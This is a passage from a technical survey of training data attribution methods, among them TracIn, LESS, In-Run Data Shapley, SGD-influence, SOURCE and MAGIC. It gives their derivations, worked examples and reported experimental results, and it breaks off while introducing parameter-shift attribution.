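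The SGD update is a sum of one share per example, and the right-hand side is linear in the update, so the predicted fall also splits into one term per example. Adding up an example's terms over training gives TracIn:

$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{t:\,z\in B_t}\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\,\nabla\ell(q,\theta_t)^\top\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$$

The expansion omits the curvature of the query's loss, so it has an error proportional to $\eta_t^2$. In the example above, the first-order scores are 1.6 and $-0.216$, and their sum is about a third too high. The steps in this example are unusually large. For a small classifier of handwritten digits, Garima and colleagues compared the predicted and actual changes in loss at individual steps for 100 test images and found a correlation of 0.978.

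### The checkpoint version

The formula still requires the parameters at every step and a record of which examples each step used. The practical version, TracInCP, uses $k$ saved checkpoints $\theta_{t_1},\dots,\theta_{t_k}$ and scores every example at all of them:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^k\eta_i\,\nabla\ell(q,\theta_{t_i})^\top\nabla\ell(z,\theta_{t_i})$$

Here $\eta_i$ is the learning rate between checkpoints $i-1$ and $i$. The derivation assumes that training uses each example once in that interval, and it takes gradients at the checkpoint instead of at the step that used the example, so the scores no longer add up exactly to the total fall in loss.

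Garima and colleagues also interpret the formula as an estimate of what would have happened if the model had trained on the example at each checkpoint. Under this interpretation, an investigator can score a text that was never in the training set, so a high score doesn't prove that the text affected the model. Like an influence function, the formula gives two copies of a sentence the same score, regardless of when the model saw each one. Garima and colleagues consider this an improvement in one sense, because another run would use a different order, but it discards information that matters for explaining a particular run.

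TracIn's scores depend on which checkpoints are used. Once training has converged, gradients are tiny and add little to the sum. In the digit classifier, scores from one checkpoint in the middle of training matched the step-by-step scores better than scores from the last checkpoint did. Garima and colleagues recommend taking checkpoints while the loss is falling steadily, and taking more of them when it is falling fast.

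### Self-influence and wrong labels

In TracIn, an example's self-influence is a weighted sum of its squared gradient lengths:

$$\mathrm{TracInCP}(z,z)=\sum_{i=1}^k\eta_i\,\|\nabla\ell(z,\theta_{t_i})\|^2$$

An example's self-influence is large if the example keeps producing large gradients during training. A mislabelled image tends to do so because similar images with correct labels push the model away from the wrong label.

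Garima and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56. They relabelled 10% of the training images, giving each one the wrong class to which a model trained on the correct labels gave the highest probability. Training on these labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. They then ranked the training images by self-influence, using only the last layer and a checkpoint every 30 epochs. The top 20% of the TracIn ranking contained more than 80% of the mislabelled images. Influence functions on the last layer found fewer than half of them in their top 20%, as did representer points, a method that expresses a prediction as a weighted sum over training examples.

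The result supports using TracIn to clean data. However, self-influence depends only on the lengths of an example's own gradients, so the test provides little evidence about whether TracIn finds the right training examples for a different query.

The mislabelled images near the top of the ranking also came from different classes at different checkpoints. Deer and frogs were more common at epoch 30, and trucks at epoch 150, probably because the model learned the classes at different times. A ranking from a single checkpoint can therefore miss examples that mattered at another stage.

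### What happens after the update

TracIn scores an example by the immediate effect of its update, regardless of how later steps change that effect. In the earlier example, the step on $c$ shrank the parameter difference caused by $a$ from 0.4 to 0.04, but the TracIn score of $a$ would be the same if training had stopped before that step. If the step on $c$ raised the query's loss, $c$ would get a negative score and the score of $a$ would not change.

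This is reasonable for describing what happened during training but misleading for predicting what removing an example would do. Garima and colleagues consider it an advantage that TracIn still credits duplicates when their leave-one-out effects are near zero. *LESS* (Xia, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) lists the same behaviour as a limitation, because two copies each get full credit although the second probably adds little. To find out how much of an update's effect remains after training, an investigator has to follow it through the later updates, as unrolled differentiation does.

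The problem is worse in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on records of its own actions and each update changes the data it collects next. *A Snapshot of Influence* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by applying TracIn within a single round of training, while the collected records are fixed. It also replaces the query's loss with other quantities, such as the log-probability of an action, since the derivation works for any differentiable function. The most harmful records often had badly wrong estimates of how good an action was, and filtering out harmful records improved training.

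### Long gradients and short answers

The dot product of two gradients is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. As with influence functions, an example with a very long gradient can therefore score highly for many unrelated queries. When Garima and colleagues applied TracIn to a classifier of Wikipedia articles, misclassified training articles were strong proponents or opponents of many different test articles. They removed these articles from the lists of proponents and opponents to make the pattern clearer.

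In instruction tuning, which trains a language model on pairs of requests and answers, answer length causes a similar bias. The loss on an answer is usually an average over its tokens. If the gradients of $n$ tokens have equal norms and unrelated directions, the norm of their average is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt n$. A 4-token answer would then have a gradient ten times as large as a 400-token answer. Xia and colleagues found that TracIn heavily favoured short answers and that models trained on its selections performed markedly worse.

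To fix this, they use cosine similarity. As with normalised influence scores, the result no longer estimates a change in loss. An example that the model already fits almost perfectly can score as highly as one that would change the weights a lot.

### Learning which parameters to trust

The plain dot product gives every parameter the same weight, although some parts of a network may carry more information about which examples matter. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, give each group of parameters, such as a layer, its own weight $w_j\geq0$:

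$$\tau(q,z)=\sum_j w_j\,g_j(q)^\top g_j(z)$$

Here $g_j$ is the part of the gradient that belongs to group $j$. Since the true influences are unknown, the method learns from its own rankings. For each query, it takes the $k$ highest-scoring training examples and adjusts the weights to raise their average score relative to the overall size of all the scores. It then ranks the examples again and repeats.

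For instance, suppose one layer scores four training examples 5, 0, 0 and 0, and another scores them 2, $-3$, 3 and $-2$. With equal weights and $k=1$, the top combined score is 7 and the root of the summed squares is 8.4, a ratio of 0.83. Using the first layer alone raises the ratio to 1, so the procedure increases that layer's weight. It would do the same if the first layer consistently gave the wrong example the highest score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the weights inherit some of the biases of the method that produced the first ranking.

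The weights were learned on separate data, and the linear datamodeling score (LDS) was measured with and without them. In this evaluation, TracIn was computed as a single dot product instead of a sum over checkpoints.

| Method | ResNet-18, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | GPT-2 small, WikiText |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.114 | 0.097 | 0.063 |
| TracIn with learned weights | 0.239 | 0.176 | 0.092 |
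| TRAK | 0.169 | 0.148 | 0.127 |
| TRAK with learned weights | 0.233 | 0.167 | 0.146 |
| EK-FAC | – | – | 0.151 |
| EK-FAC with learned weights | – | – | 0.183 |

On images, weighted TracIn did at least as well as TRAK, which needs a matrix inverse. On GPT-2, it still scored well below unweighted EK-FAC, so weighting each layer did not make up for the lack of a curvature correction. The weights also helped to find wrong labels on ImageNet, though less than the CIFAR-10 result might suggest. For ResNet-18, TracIn scored 54.4% without the weights and 61.5% with them, compared with 50% for a random ranking.

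The weight given to each parameter partly determines what kind of resemblance the scores reflect. Li and colleagues trained an image generator on images with known subjects, styles and backgrounds, and used D-TRAK, a version of TRAK for such models. Weights learned for subjects raised the share of the top ten training images with the same subject as the generated image from 19.4% to 50.6%, measured on subjects not used to learn the weights. The same weights lowered the share with the matching style from 61.8% to 30.6%.

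### Cancellation in late layers

To save computation, many researchers calculate TracIn only for the last layer, as Garima and colleagues did on CIFAR-10. Yeh, Taly and colleagues, in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022), argue that this can give poor results because examples push shared parameters in opposite directions. If half the training examples push a bias term up and the other half push it down, the bias hardly moves and contributes little to what the model learned, but it still adds a large positive or negative amount to every example's score.

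They measure this with a cancellation ratio. For parameters $W$, it compares the total length of the examples' separate pushes with the distance that $W$ actually moved between checkpoints:

$$C(W)=\frac{\sum_c\sum_i\eta_c\,\|\nabla_W\ell(z_i,\theta_c)\|}{\sum_c\|W_{c+1}-W_c\|}$$

In a small news classifier, the ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the weights. The model had more than 21,000 parameters, and leaving out the 102 biases noticeably improved the scores. To compare layers, Yeh and colleagues removed the most helpful or most harmful training examples for a query, retrained the model, and recorded the average change in its prediction for the correct class.

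| Layer used for TracIn | Cancellation ratio | Helpful examples removed | Harmful examples removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (word embeddings) | 1,863 | −0.077 | +0.045 |
| Second | 2,019 | −0.075 | +0.022 |
| Third | 3,126 | +0.012 | +0.006 |
| Last | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | 2,368 | −0.065 | +0.046 |

Accurate scores should give a negative number in the third column and a positive number in the fourth. The last layer's number in the fourth column was negative, because removing the examples scored as harmful made the prediction worse.

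Yeh and colleagues therefore compute TracIn on the word embeddings, the vectors that represent individual words at the model's input. A word's embedding has a non-zero gradient only if the word occurs in the text, so the score is a sum over words that the two texts share:

$$\mathrm{TracIn\text{-}WE}(z,q)=\sum_{w\in z\cap q}\nabla_w\ell(z,\theta)^\top\nabla_w\ell(q,\theta)$$

The formula omits the sum over checkpoints and the learning rates. It measures more than word overlap, because each gradient passes through all the later layers and depends on context. The gradients for "not" had a dot product of 0.34 when "not" negated the verb in both sentences, and $-0.05$ when one sentence used "not only" instead. Texts with no ordinary words in common still share the special tokens that mark their start and end.

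On a BERT model that classified comments as toxic, removing helpful examples lowered the prediction for the correct class by 0.100 when the examples were chosen by embedding scores and by 0.013 when they were chosen by last-layer scores. For news topics the figures were 0.166 and 0.021. All four are averages over ten retrainings for each number of removed examples. Yeh and colleagues limit their claim about the last layer to models trained throughout to produce a single classification, and say it may not hold for models that generate text. Cancellation also matters less for self-influence, where every contribution is positive, which may explain why the last layer was enough to find mislabelled images.

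### Adjusting the gradients for Adam

TracIn's derivation uses the plain SGD update, but the first-order expansion works for any small update. LESS therefore replaces the training example's gradient with $\Gamma(z,\theta)$, the direction in which Adam would move the parameters if the next mini-batch contained only $z$. With $\bar\eta_i$ for the average learning rate in epoch $i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{Inf}_{\mathrm{Adam}}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^N\bar\eta_i\,\cos\big(\nabla\ell(q,\theta_i),\,\Gamma(z,\theta_i)\big)$$

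The query keeps its ordinary gradient because it only measures the result of the update. Swapping $z$ and $q$ can therefore change the score, unlike in an influence function or TracInCP. Computing $\Gamma$ also requires Adam's running averages.

Xia and colleagues designed LESS to choose instruction-tuning data for a particular skill. The scores depend on checkpoints, which in turn depend on the data chosen, so they first warm up the model by fine-tuning it for four epochs on a random 5% of about 270,000 examples. They then score every example against a few sample questions, using randomly projected gradients, and train a fresh model on the top 5%.

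| Model and test | Random 5% | LESS 5% | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama-2 7B, multilingual questions (TyDiQA) | 52.7 | 56.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama-2 7B, reasoning (BBH) | 38.9 | 41.5 | 43.2 |
| Mistral 7B, general knowledge | 60.0 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral 7B, multilingual questions | 56.9 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Mistral 7B, reasoning | 54.5 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

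With one checkpoint instead of four, Llama-2's average over the three tests fell from 49.3 to 47.8, compared with 46.0 for random data. Computing the gradients took 48 hours on one A100 GPU, which was most of the total computation.

The results show that the scores can identify useful data, but not that they reveal what a trained model learned from each example. Scores computed with Llama-2 7B were also useful for selecting data for Mistral 7B, even though they could not reflect Mistral's training history. In *OptiSelect*, Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi (2026) similarly found that matching the scores to the optimizer did not always select the best data. They selected examples at every step of pretraining, using scores adjusted for five optimizers. Scores adjusted for AdamW worked best even when the model was trained with Muon. With Lion, which keeps only the sign of each parameter's update,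 past gradients can determine almost all the signs, so the candidates' scores barely differ.

### In-Run Data Shapley

*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) reaches TracIn from a different starting point. It treats each training step as a game in which the examples in the mini-batch share credit for the change in the query's loss. Each subset's score is how much the loss would have fallen if the step had used only that subset. An example's In-Run Data Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values over all steps.

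Under the first-order expansion, an example makes the same difference to every subset. Its Shapley value for the step is then exactly its TracIn term, so TracIn also follows from the Shapley rules for fair division. A second-order expansion adds the interactions within the batch. Writing $\tilde\eta_t$ for $\eta_t/|B_t|$, $g$ for gradients at $\theta_t$ and $H_q$ for the Hessian of the query's loss, the value of $z$ at step $t$ is

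$$\tilde\eta_t\,g_q^\top g_z-\frac{\tilde\eta_t^2}{2}\,g_z^\top H_q\sum_{j\in B_t}g_j$$

Wang and colleagues use the opposite sign, so helpful examples have negative values. In the one-parameter model, a step on the mini-batch of $a$ and $b$ moves $\theta$ from 1 to 1.35 and lowers the query's loss by 0.639. The first-order values are 0.8 and $-0.1$, which add up to 0.7. The second-order values are 0.730 and $-0.091$, which add up to the actual fall. If a batch contains several copies of an example, the second term usually reduces each copy's credit. It does not do so for copies in different batches, where most duplicates in a large dataset end up.

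Computing a separate gradient for every example would slow training greatly. Wang and colleagues avoid this with the product structure $a\otimes\delta$ that K-FAC and LoGra also use. For single inputs, the dot product of two such gradients is

$$(a_z\otimes\delta_z)^\top(a_q\otimes\delta_q)=(a_z^\top a_q)(\delta_z^\top\delta_q)$$

Ordinary training already computes all four vectors once the query is in the batch. On GPT-2 small, training processed 76.2 examples per second without attribution, 70.5 with first-order values and 34.4 with second-order values. Computing first-order values from separate gradients reduced the rate to 4.2. The method makes TracIn practical at every step instead of at a few checkpoints, but the query has to be known before training starts.

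Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on about 10 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of text, and used the Pile's validation set as the query. About 16% of the training texts had harmful second-order values. A model retrained without those texts reached the same test loss in about 25% fewer steps, not counting the first run needed to find them. The values also changed during training: for a mathematical query, general web text helped at first, then did harm, and finally had almost no effect. Scores from the final model alone cannot show this sequence.

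In another test, Wang and colleagues rewrote training texts and used the results as queries. Among about 320,000 training texts, the original ranked first for a close paraphrase and around 140th for a new text on a similar topic. For the new text, a search based on word overlap ranked the original about 20,900th. They conclude that some data owners should receive royalties even for outputs that don't resemble their work. A high rank is weak support for this, because it doesn't show that the text contributed much.

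These values use the SGD formula even for models trained with Adam. Ding and colleagues derived a version for Adam and compared both formulas with the loss changes from explicit single Adam updates. The correlation was 0.999 for their version and 0.843 for the SGD formula. A faster approximation agreed closely with their full formula and let training run at 95% of its normal speed. In their own paraphrase test, with about 1,000 texts and a small language model, the original text ranked 150th on average under the SGD formula and 7th under theirs. The SGD formula had done much better in the Pile experiment, so the effect of ignoring Adam seems to depend on the setting. The explicit updates also started from fixed running averages, so the 0.999 correlation does not test how an example affects later updates by changing those averages.

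## Differentiating through the training run

Unlike TracIn, unrolled differentiation follows the effect of each update through to the end of training. It treats the run as a single calculation that turns the initial parameters into the final ones, and applies the chain rule to it. The method doesn't require the model to be at a minimum or the Hessian to be invertible, but it does require a record of the run.

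### Following one update to the end

*Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD* (Hara, Nitanda and Maehara, 2019) compares an SGD run with a second run that has the same starting parameters and mini-batches but leaves out one example $z$. It calls the difference between the two runs' parameters the SGD-influence of $z$.

Suppose $z$ appears only at step $s$. Leaving out its share of that update creates a difference of

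$$\Delta_{s+1}=\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\nabla\ell(z,\theta_s)$$

After that, both runs train on the same mini-batches but compute their gradients at different parameters. If $L_t$ is the average loss on the mini-batch at step $t$ and $H_t$ is its Hessian, then

$$\Delta_{t+1}=\Delta_t-\eta_t\left[\nabla L_t(\theta_t+\Delta_t)-\nabla L_t(\theta_t)\right]\approx(I-\eta_tH_t)\,\Delta_t$$

The approximation assumes that the gradient changes linearly between the two runs. Repeating it for every later step gives the SGD-influence formula:

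$$\Delta_T\approx(I-\eta_{T-1}H_{T-1})\cdots(I-\eta_{s+1}H_{s+1})\,\frac{\eta_s}{|B_s|}\nabla\ell(z,\theta_s)$$

The dot product of $\Delta_T$ with the query's gradient at $\theta_T$ estimates how much the removal changes the query's loss. If the run used $z$ several times, the total estimate is the sum of the estimates for each use.

Each factor describes what one training step does to an existing difference between the runs. Along a direction with curvature $\gamma$, it multiplies the difference by $1-\eta\gamma$. With a learning rate of 0.1, the possibilities are:

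| Curvature | Factor | Effect on the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Stays the same |
| 5 | 0.5 | Halves |
| 15 | −0.5 | Halves and changes sign |
| 25 | −1.5 | Grows by half and changes sign |
| −1 | 1.1 | Grows by a tenth |

In the one-parameter model, the curvature for $c$ is 9, which makes the factor 0.1, so the step on $c$ shrank the difference caused by $a$ from 0.4 to 0.04. For a query with $x=1$ and $y=3$, the formula predicts that removing $a$ raises the final loss by 0.0786, and the actual rise is 0.0794. TracIn scores $a$ at 0.8, mainly because it omits the factor for $c$.

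An algorithm can avoid multiplying these matrices together by starting with the query's gradient $u$ at the end of training and working backwards. At each step, it takes the dot product of $u$ with the gradient of every example in the mini-batch, then replaces $u$ with $u-\eta_tH_tu$. One backward pass therefore scores all the training examples for one query.

Hara and colleagues tested the formula on sets of 200 training examples, which were small enough to rerun training without each example in turn. The table shows Kendall's $\tau$ between the predicted and actual effects on the average validation loss:

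| Dataset | Logistic regression, SGD-influence | Logistic regression, influence function | Neural network, SGD-influence | Neural network, influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census records | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.54 |
| Newsgroup posts | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The test favours SGD-influence because the reference is the quantity it estimates. Even so, the accuracy of SGD-influence fell sharply in a network with only two hidden layers of eight units. Hara and colleagues also proved an upper limit on the error for non-convex losses, and this limit grows exponentially with the square root of the number of steps.

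Going back through only the last of 20 epochs saves storage, and on MNIST and CIFAR-10 it identified harmful images about as well as going back through the whole run. However, retraining in the main test also left out the images only in the last epoch, so the test could not detect the effects of using them earlier.

### SOURCE: a few segments instead of every step

*Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduces SOURCE, a method that avoids storing every step. It divides the run into a few segments and assumes that the average gradient and curvature stay constant within each one.

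Consider a segment of $K$ steps with average learning rate $\bar\eta$, and a direction with average curvature $\gamma$. The segment multiplies any difference that existed at its start by $(1-\bar\eta\gamma)^K$, which is roughly $e^{-\bar\eta K\gamma}$. If an example's average gradient in this direction is $g$ and the training set has $n$ examples, removing the example throughout the segment adds a new difference of about

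$$\frac gn\cdot\frac{1-e^{-\bar\eta K\gamma}}{\gamma}$$

SOURCE computes this for each segment, multiplies it by the shrinkage from every later segment, and adds up the results. Updates from early segments therefore have little effect in steep directions but keep their full effect in flat ones.

The second fraction is close to $1/\gamma$ in steep directions and to $\bar\eta K$ in flat ones. A damped influence function, which multiplies by $1/(\gamma+\lambda)$, behaves nearly the same way if $\lambda=1/(\bar\eta K)$. For example, if $\bar\eta=0.1$ and $K=100$, then $\lambda$ is 0.1. The two multipliers are then 0.100 and 0.099 for a curvature of 10, 6.3 and 5.0 for a curvature of 0.1, and both about 10 for a curvature of 0.0001. An influence function is thus roughly SOURCE with a single segment. This also lets investigators interpret the damping constant, which they usually choose by hand,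 in terms of the length of training.

In most of their experiments, Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in three segments and approximated the curvature with EK-FAC. This takes about six times as much computation as an EK-FAC influence function. With scores from a single model, SOURCE had a higher linear datamodeling score (LDS) than influence functions and TracIn on every task, including language modelling with GPT-2. It also beat TRAK on every task except language modelling, where they did not test TRAK.

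SOURCE's advantage was clearest where the assumptions behind influence functions fail. When training stopped after three epochs on partly corrupted data, SOURCE did best and influence functions did worse than TracIn. In another test, a network was first trained on digits rotated by four different angles, then on digits rotated by a fifth. SOURCE was also the most accurate at estimating how images from the first stage affected the final model, because it accounts for how much of their effect the second stage removed, while influence functions have to treat the two stages as one dataset.

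SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over random data orders, without using the exact step at which the example appeared. This lets it distinguish pretraining examples from fine-tuning examples, but it gives two copies of a sentence the same score if they appear in the same segment of training.

### Replaying the run to get an exact derivative

Exact unrolling needs the state of the run at every step. With Adam, that state consists of the parameters and Adam's two running averages. For a model with a billion parameters, one state takes 12 gigabytes at four bytes per number, so storing the states for 10,000 steps would take 120 terabytes.

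*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that reduces the memory needed to differentiate through a training run. If training is deterministic, REPLAY can recover any state by restarting from an earlier one and repeating the steps in between. It divides the run into $k$ equal segments and saves the state at the start of each. It then replays the last segment, saving the starts of $k$ smaller segments, and continues in this way until it has a short sequence of consecutive states in memory. It differentiates through those states, deletes them and moves on to the preceding ones. For $T$ steps, this requires storing about $k\log_kT$ states and using the compute of about $1+\log_kT$ training runs. With $k=10$ and 10,000 steps, that is about 40 states and five runs.

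The result is a metagradient, which is the derivative of a trained model's behaviour with respect to a choice made before training. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, take that choice to be the weight $w_i$ of each training example in the loss. If $f(w)$ is the query's loss after training with weights $w$, they predict the effect of removing a group $S$ as

$$f(w_{-S})-f(\mathbf 1)\approx-\sum_{i\in S}\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\bigg|_{w=\mathbf 1}$$

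where $\mathbf 1$ gives every example a weight of one, and $w_{-S}$ sets the weights in $S$ to zero. The derivative passes through the actual update rule, including Adam's running averages, so it needs no approximation of the Hessian and no assumption that the optimizer was SGD.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC's predictions by retraining with the same initial parameters and data order but without a random 1% of the examples. The LDS was 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for the earlier methods they tested, TRAK and EK-FAC. For Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned on instructions with LoRA, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC predicted the size of the changes in loss as well as their order. Its accuracy fell as they removed more of the data, up to 20%.

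These scores are not comparable with the LDS values in earlier sections, because fixing the seed removes the noise that limits the LDS of even a perfect method. It also changes the target to how one particular run would have responded to a change in its training data, which TRAK and EK-FAC are not designed to predict.

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for every query, and each pass takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. One query on CIFAR-10 took 15 minutes on an A100 GPU, while the two earlier methods took 20 to 100 times as long. But those methods need little extra compute for additional queries, whereas 1,000 queries with MAGIC would take as much compute as 3,000 to 5,000 training runs.

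MAGIC also requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights $w$ must not change the derivative much. Engstrom and colleagues found that standard training routines often gave infinite metagradients. They measure smoothness by training three times, with $w$ shifted by zero, one and two small steps in the same direction, and comparing the two resulting changes in the outcome. They then adjust the training procedure until the changes are similar. Ilyas and Engstrom found that it was enough to begin the attribution after a few hundred training steps, but examples from those steps then get no score.

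### Sharing replays among many queries

The backward pass is linear in the query's gradient, so starting it with the sum of two queries' gradients gives each training example the sum of its scores for the two queries. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) uses this linearity to estimate the scores for many queries from a smaller number of replays.

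Each replay measures one weighted combination of the queries' score lists. The method estimates each query's own list as the closest weighted combination of the measured lists. Finding this estimate requires the dot product of each query's unknown list with every measured list, so the method follows each replay with an extra forward pass through training. This pass gives the dot products of the newly measured list with every query's list.

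The method has two versions, which choose the combinations differently. MAGE minimises the total error in the scores, while SPELL gives every query equal importance. The table shows the LDS of SPELL for 500 queries after removing 1% of the training data:

| Replays | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 92-million-parameter language model, short stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

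A fifth of the replays thus gives about half of MAGIC's accuracy. On CIFAR-10, MAGE reproduced the scores with a relative error of 16% from 100 replays, but its LDS was 0.34. Queries with large scores dominate the total error, so a method can reproduce those scores well and still miss most of the pattern in the other queries' scores. An investigator who cares about only a few outputs would do better to compute the exact scores for those outputs.

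### Modelling AdamW

Deng and colleagues divide the errors of unrolled methods into three types. A config-level error occurs when the formula describes a different training procedure from the one used, such as SGD when the model was trained with AdamW. An algorithm-level error comes from approximations such as treating each step as linear. System-level errors, such as rounding and small differences between GPU calculations, were minor in their experiments.

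To remove the mismatch between optimizers, they derived AdamW-influence. Because a removal also alters both of Adam's running averages, the method tracks three differences between the runs instead of one: $\Delta^\theta$ in the parameters, $\Delta^m$ in the average gradient and $\Delta^v$ in the average squared gradient. At each step after the one that used the example, the mini-batch gradient differs by about $r_t=H_t\Delta^\theta_t$. Leaving out Adam's correction for starting at zero, the three differences then change as follows:

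$$\Delta^m_t=\beta_1\Delta^m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)\,r_t,\qquad \Delta^v_t=\beta_2\Delta^v_{t-1}+2(1-\beta_2)\,g_t\odot r_t$$

$$\Delta^\theta_{t+1}=\Delta^\theta_t-\eta_t\left[\lambda\Delta^\theta_t+\frac{\Delta^m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}-\frac{m_t\odot\Delta^v_t}{2\sqrt{v_t}\,(\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon)^2}\right]$$

where $\odot$ multiplies vectors entry by entry, as do the fractions, and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. The last term shows how the removal rescales the updates from other examples. Tracking three differences takes about three times as much computation and working memory as SGD-influence.

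Deng and colleagues trained models with AdamW and compared both methods with measured trajectory-specific leave-one-out effects, for which they dropped an example from one step and replayed the rest. The table gives the rank correlations at the highest and lowest learning rates for each model:

| Model | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fully connected network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.205 | 0.075 |
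| | 0.00001 | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional network, MNIST | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 0.00001 | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 0.0000005 | 0.665 | 0.330 |

Modelling the right optimizer helped in every case, and it nearly doubled the correlation for GPT-2 at the higher learning rate. But a high learning rate could still make the scores almost useless. A larger step moves the two runs further apart, which makes the linear approximation less accurate, and the errors accumulate over the remaining steps. Scores for examples near the end of training were close to perfect at all three learning rates tested on MNIST.

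The same trade-off affects data selection. Deng and colleagues chose training examples during a run by estimating each example's effect $K$ steps later. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's later effect but accumulates more error. On MNIST, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001.

### Why long products fail

None of the training runs in the table above lasted more than about 100 steps. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to a full run of 30,518 steps. The model had 86 million parameters and was trained from scratch on data that was half web text and half artificial arithmetic. The queries were problems that required an addition followed by a multiplication, an order that never appeared in the training data.

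The vector $u$ in the backward pass grew by 0.4–0.5% per step, and 44.7% of the scores were too large for the computer to represent. A number that starts at 1 and grows by 0.5% per step exceeds the single-precision limit of about $3.4\times10^{38}$ after roughly 17,800 steps. Because the pass runs backwards, the scores that overflowed belong to the earliest part of training.

A number format with a wider range would prevent the overflow but wouldn't make the scores useful. Over the whole run, growth of 0.5% per step multiplies a difference by about $10^{66}$, and removing a block of text cannot change the loss by nearly that much. The derivative is correct, but only for changes to the block's weight that are far smaller than removing it. If two runs start a millionth apart and separate at 0.5% per step, they are 1 apart after about 2,800 steps. By then their gradients may come from different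 parts of the loss surface, and the Hessians of the original run no longer describe what happens in the other.

Lee and colleagues also repeated the backward pass with a limit on the length of $u$. This did not change the trained model. All the scores were then finite, but their LDS was only 0.217 for one seed and 0.168 for another. With 12 retrainings per seed, neither was distinguishable from zero. Limiting $u$ changes the relative sizes of scores from different steps, and $u$ probably still points mostly in the directions that grew fastest. Stronger damping in the optimizer can make training smoother, but it stopped the model from learning to solve any of the 200 test problems.

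Attribution worked much better over short windows. Lee and colleagues took four checkpoints from a model with 152 million parameters, continued training from each for 100 steps, and scored only the text used in those steps. To test the scores, they retrained from the same checkpoint 48 times per window, removing 1% of the blocks each time. The median LDS was at least 0.99 in three windows and 0.86 in the fourth, which began when the model had just started to solve test problems. In six windows from the two models, a gradient dot product at a single checkpoint had an LDS near zero.

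On the smaller model, the LDS fell to −0.08 with a 400-step window. The longer windows also had smaller mini-batches, because the total amount of text was fixed, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the fall came from length alone. No window length is safe in every setting, so an investigator has to check each setting by retraining.

### Rankings that hold for one run

Even an accurate derivative describes only the effect of a small change in a training example's weight, with the initial parameters and the order of the data fixed. Adding up these derivatives ignores interactions between examples, such as two redundant documents. Chen and colleagues found that the LDS of exact scores on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they removed 5% of the images instead of 1%.

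The scores from one run may also be poor predictors of the scores in another. Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in windows with different seeds, batch sizes or optimizers, and the rankings had correlations of −0.01 to 0.09. A block that ranked among the most helpful in one run was no more likely than chance to do so in another.

Patterns across families of data did recur. The arithmetic text came in four families: worked examples, single arithmetic facts, descriptions in words, and code. Worked examples and single facts appeared among the most helpful 5% of blocks 2.1 to 2.6 times as often as their share of the data would predict. They were similarly over-represented among the most harmful 5%. A family's high share of the top scores therefore showed that the model was sensitive to it, but not that it was helpful overall.

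To measure the overall benefit, Lee and colleagues deleted each family and continued training for eight epochs from the checkpoint where the skill first appeared. The table shows the average number of test problems solved over three seeds:

| Deleted data | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |
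| Random blocks, same amount | 148 |

The four families ranked in the same order as their window scores, but the scores did not indicate that deleting the worked examples would leave the model unable to solve any problems. The worked examples were also the only family in the test's format, so the model may have lost the format as well as the arithmetic.

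## Parameter-shift attribution: recording which data moved which weights

Parameter-shift attribution starts from the weights rather than from a query. An investigator finds the largest weight changes in the training record and looks up the texts that caused them.

Krzyzanowski (2023) described the method in *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The method is unrelated to the parameter-shift rule in quantum computing, a way to calculate the gradient of a quantum circuit.

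### Logging every update

Krzyzanowski trained a small transformer on WikiText2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model had three layers, four attention heads per layer and 12.2 million parameters. Training used plain SGD for five epochs of 2,928 mini-batches, each with 20 texts of 35 tokens.

At first, Krzyzanowski compared each mini-batch's total update with the texts in it, but found no discernible relationship. The next step was to split the update into one share per text:

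$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\sum_{z\in B_t}\Delta_t(z),\qquad \Delta_t(z)=-\frac{\eta_t}{|B_t|}\nabla_\theta\ell(z,\theta_t)$$

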